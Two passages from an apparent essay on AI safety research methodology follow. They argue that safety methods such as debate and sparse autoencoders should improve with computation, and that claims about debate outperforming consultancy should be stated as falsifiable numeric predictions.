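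A method is not suspect just because it needs computation. *The Sweet Lesson* argues that solutions to AI safety should improve as computation grows, and it includes debate and sparse autoencoders among its examples. Under its proposal, theorists would work out what a method achieves in the ideal limit, and experimenters would check whether the conditions for reaching that limit hold in practice. Ren and colleagues similarly write that a good safety method should strengthen the connection between scale and safety. On a test of how well models resist direct requests for harmful material, the correlation with capability was −0.51 for base models and 0.08 for chat models. Training therefore seems to have stopped the more capable models from being less safe.

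A defender of debate could make the same kind of claim about existing models by predicting that judges' accuracy will rise faster with the debater's ability under debate than under consultancy. To satisfy Meehl, the prediction should give a range, such as two to four extra points of accuracy for every 100 points of Elo rating, because "faster" alone would be true half the time by luck. If accuracy rises at the same rate under both methods from the weakest available model to the strongest, the defender needs a specific reason to expect the rates to differ at the next model.
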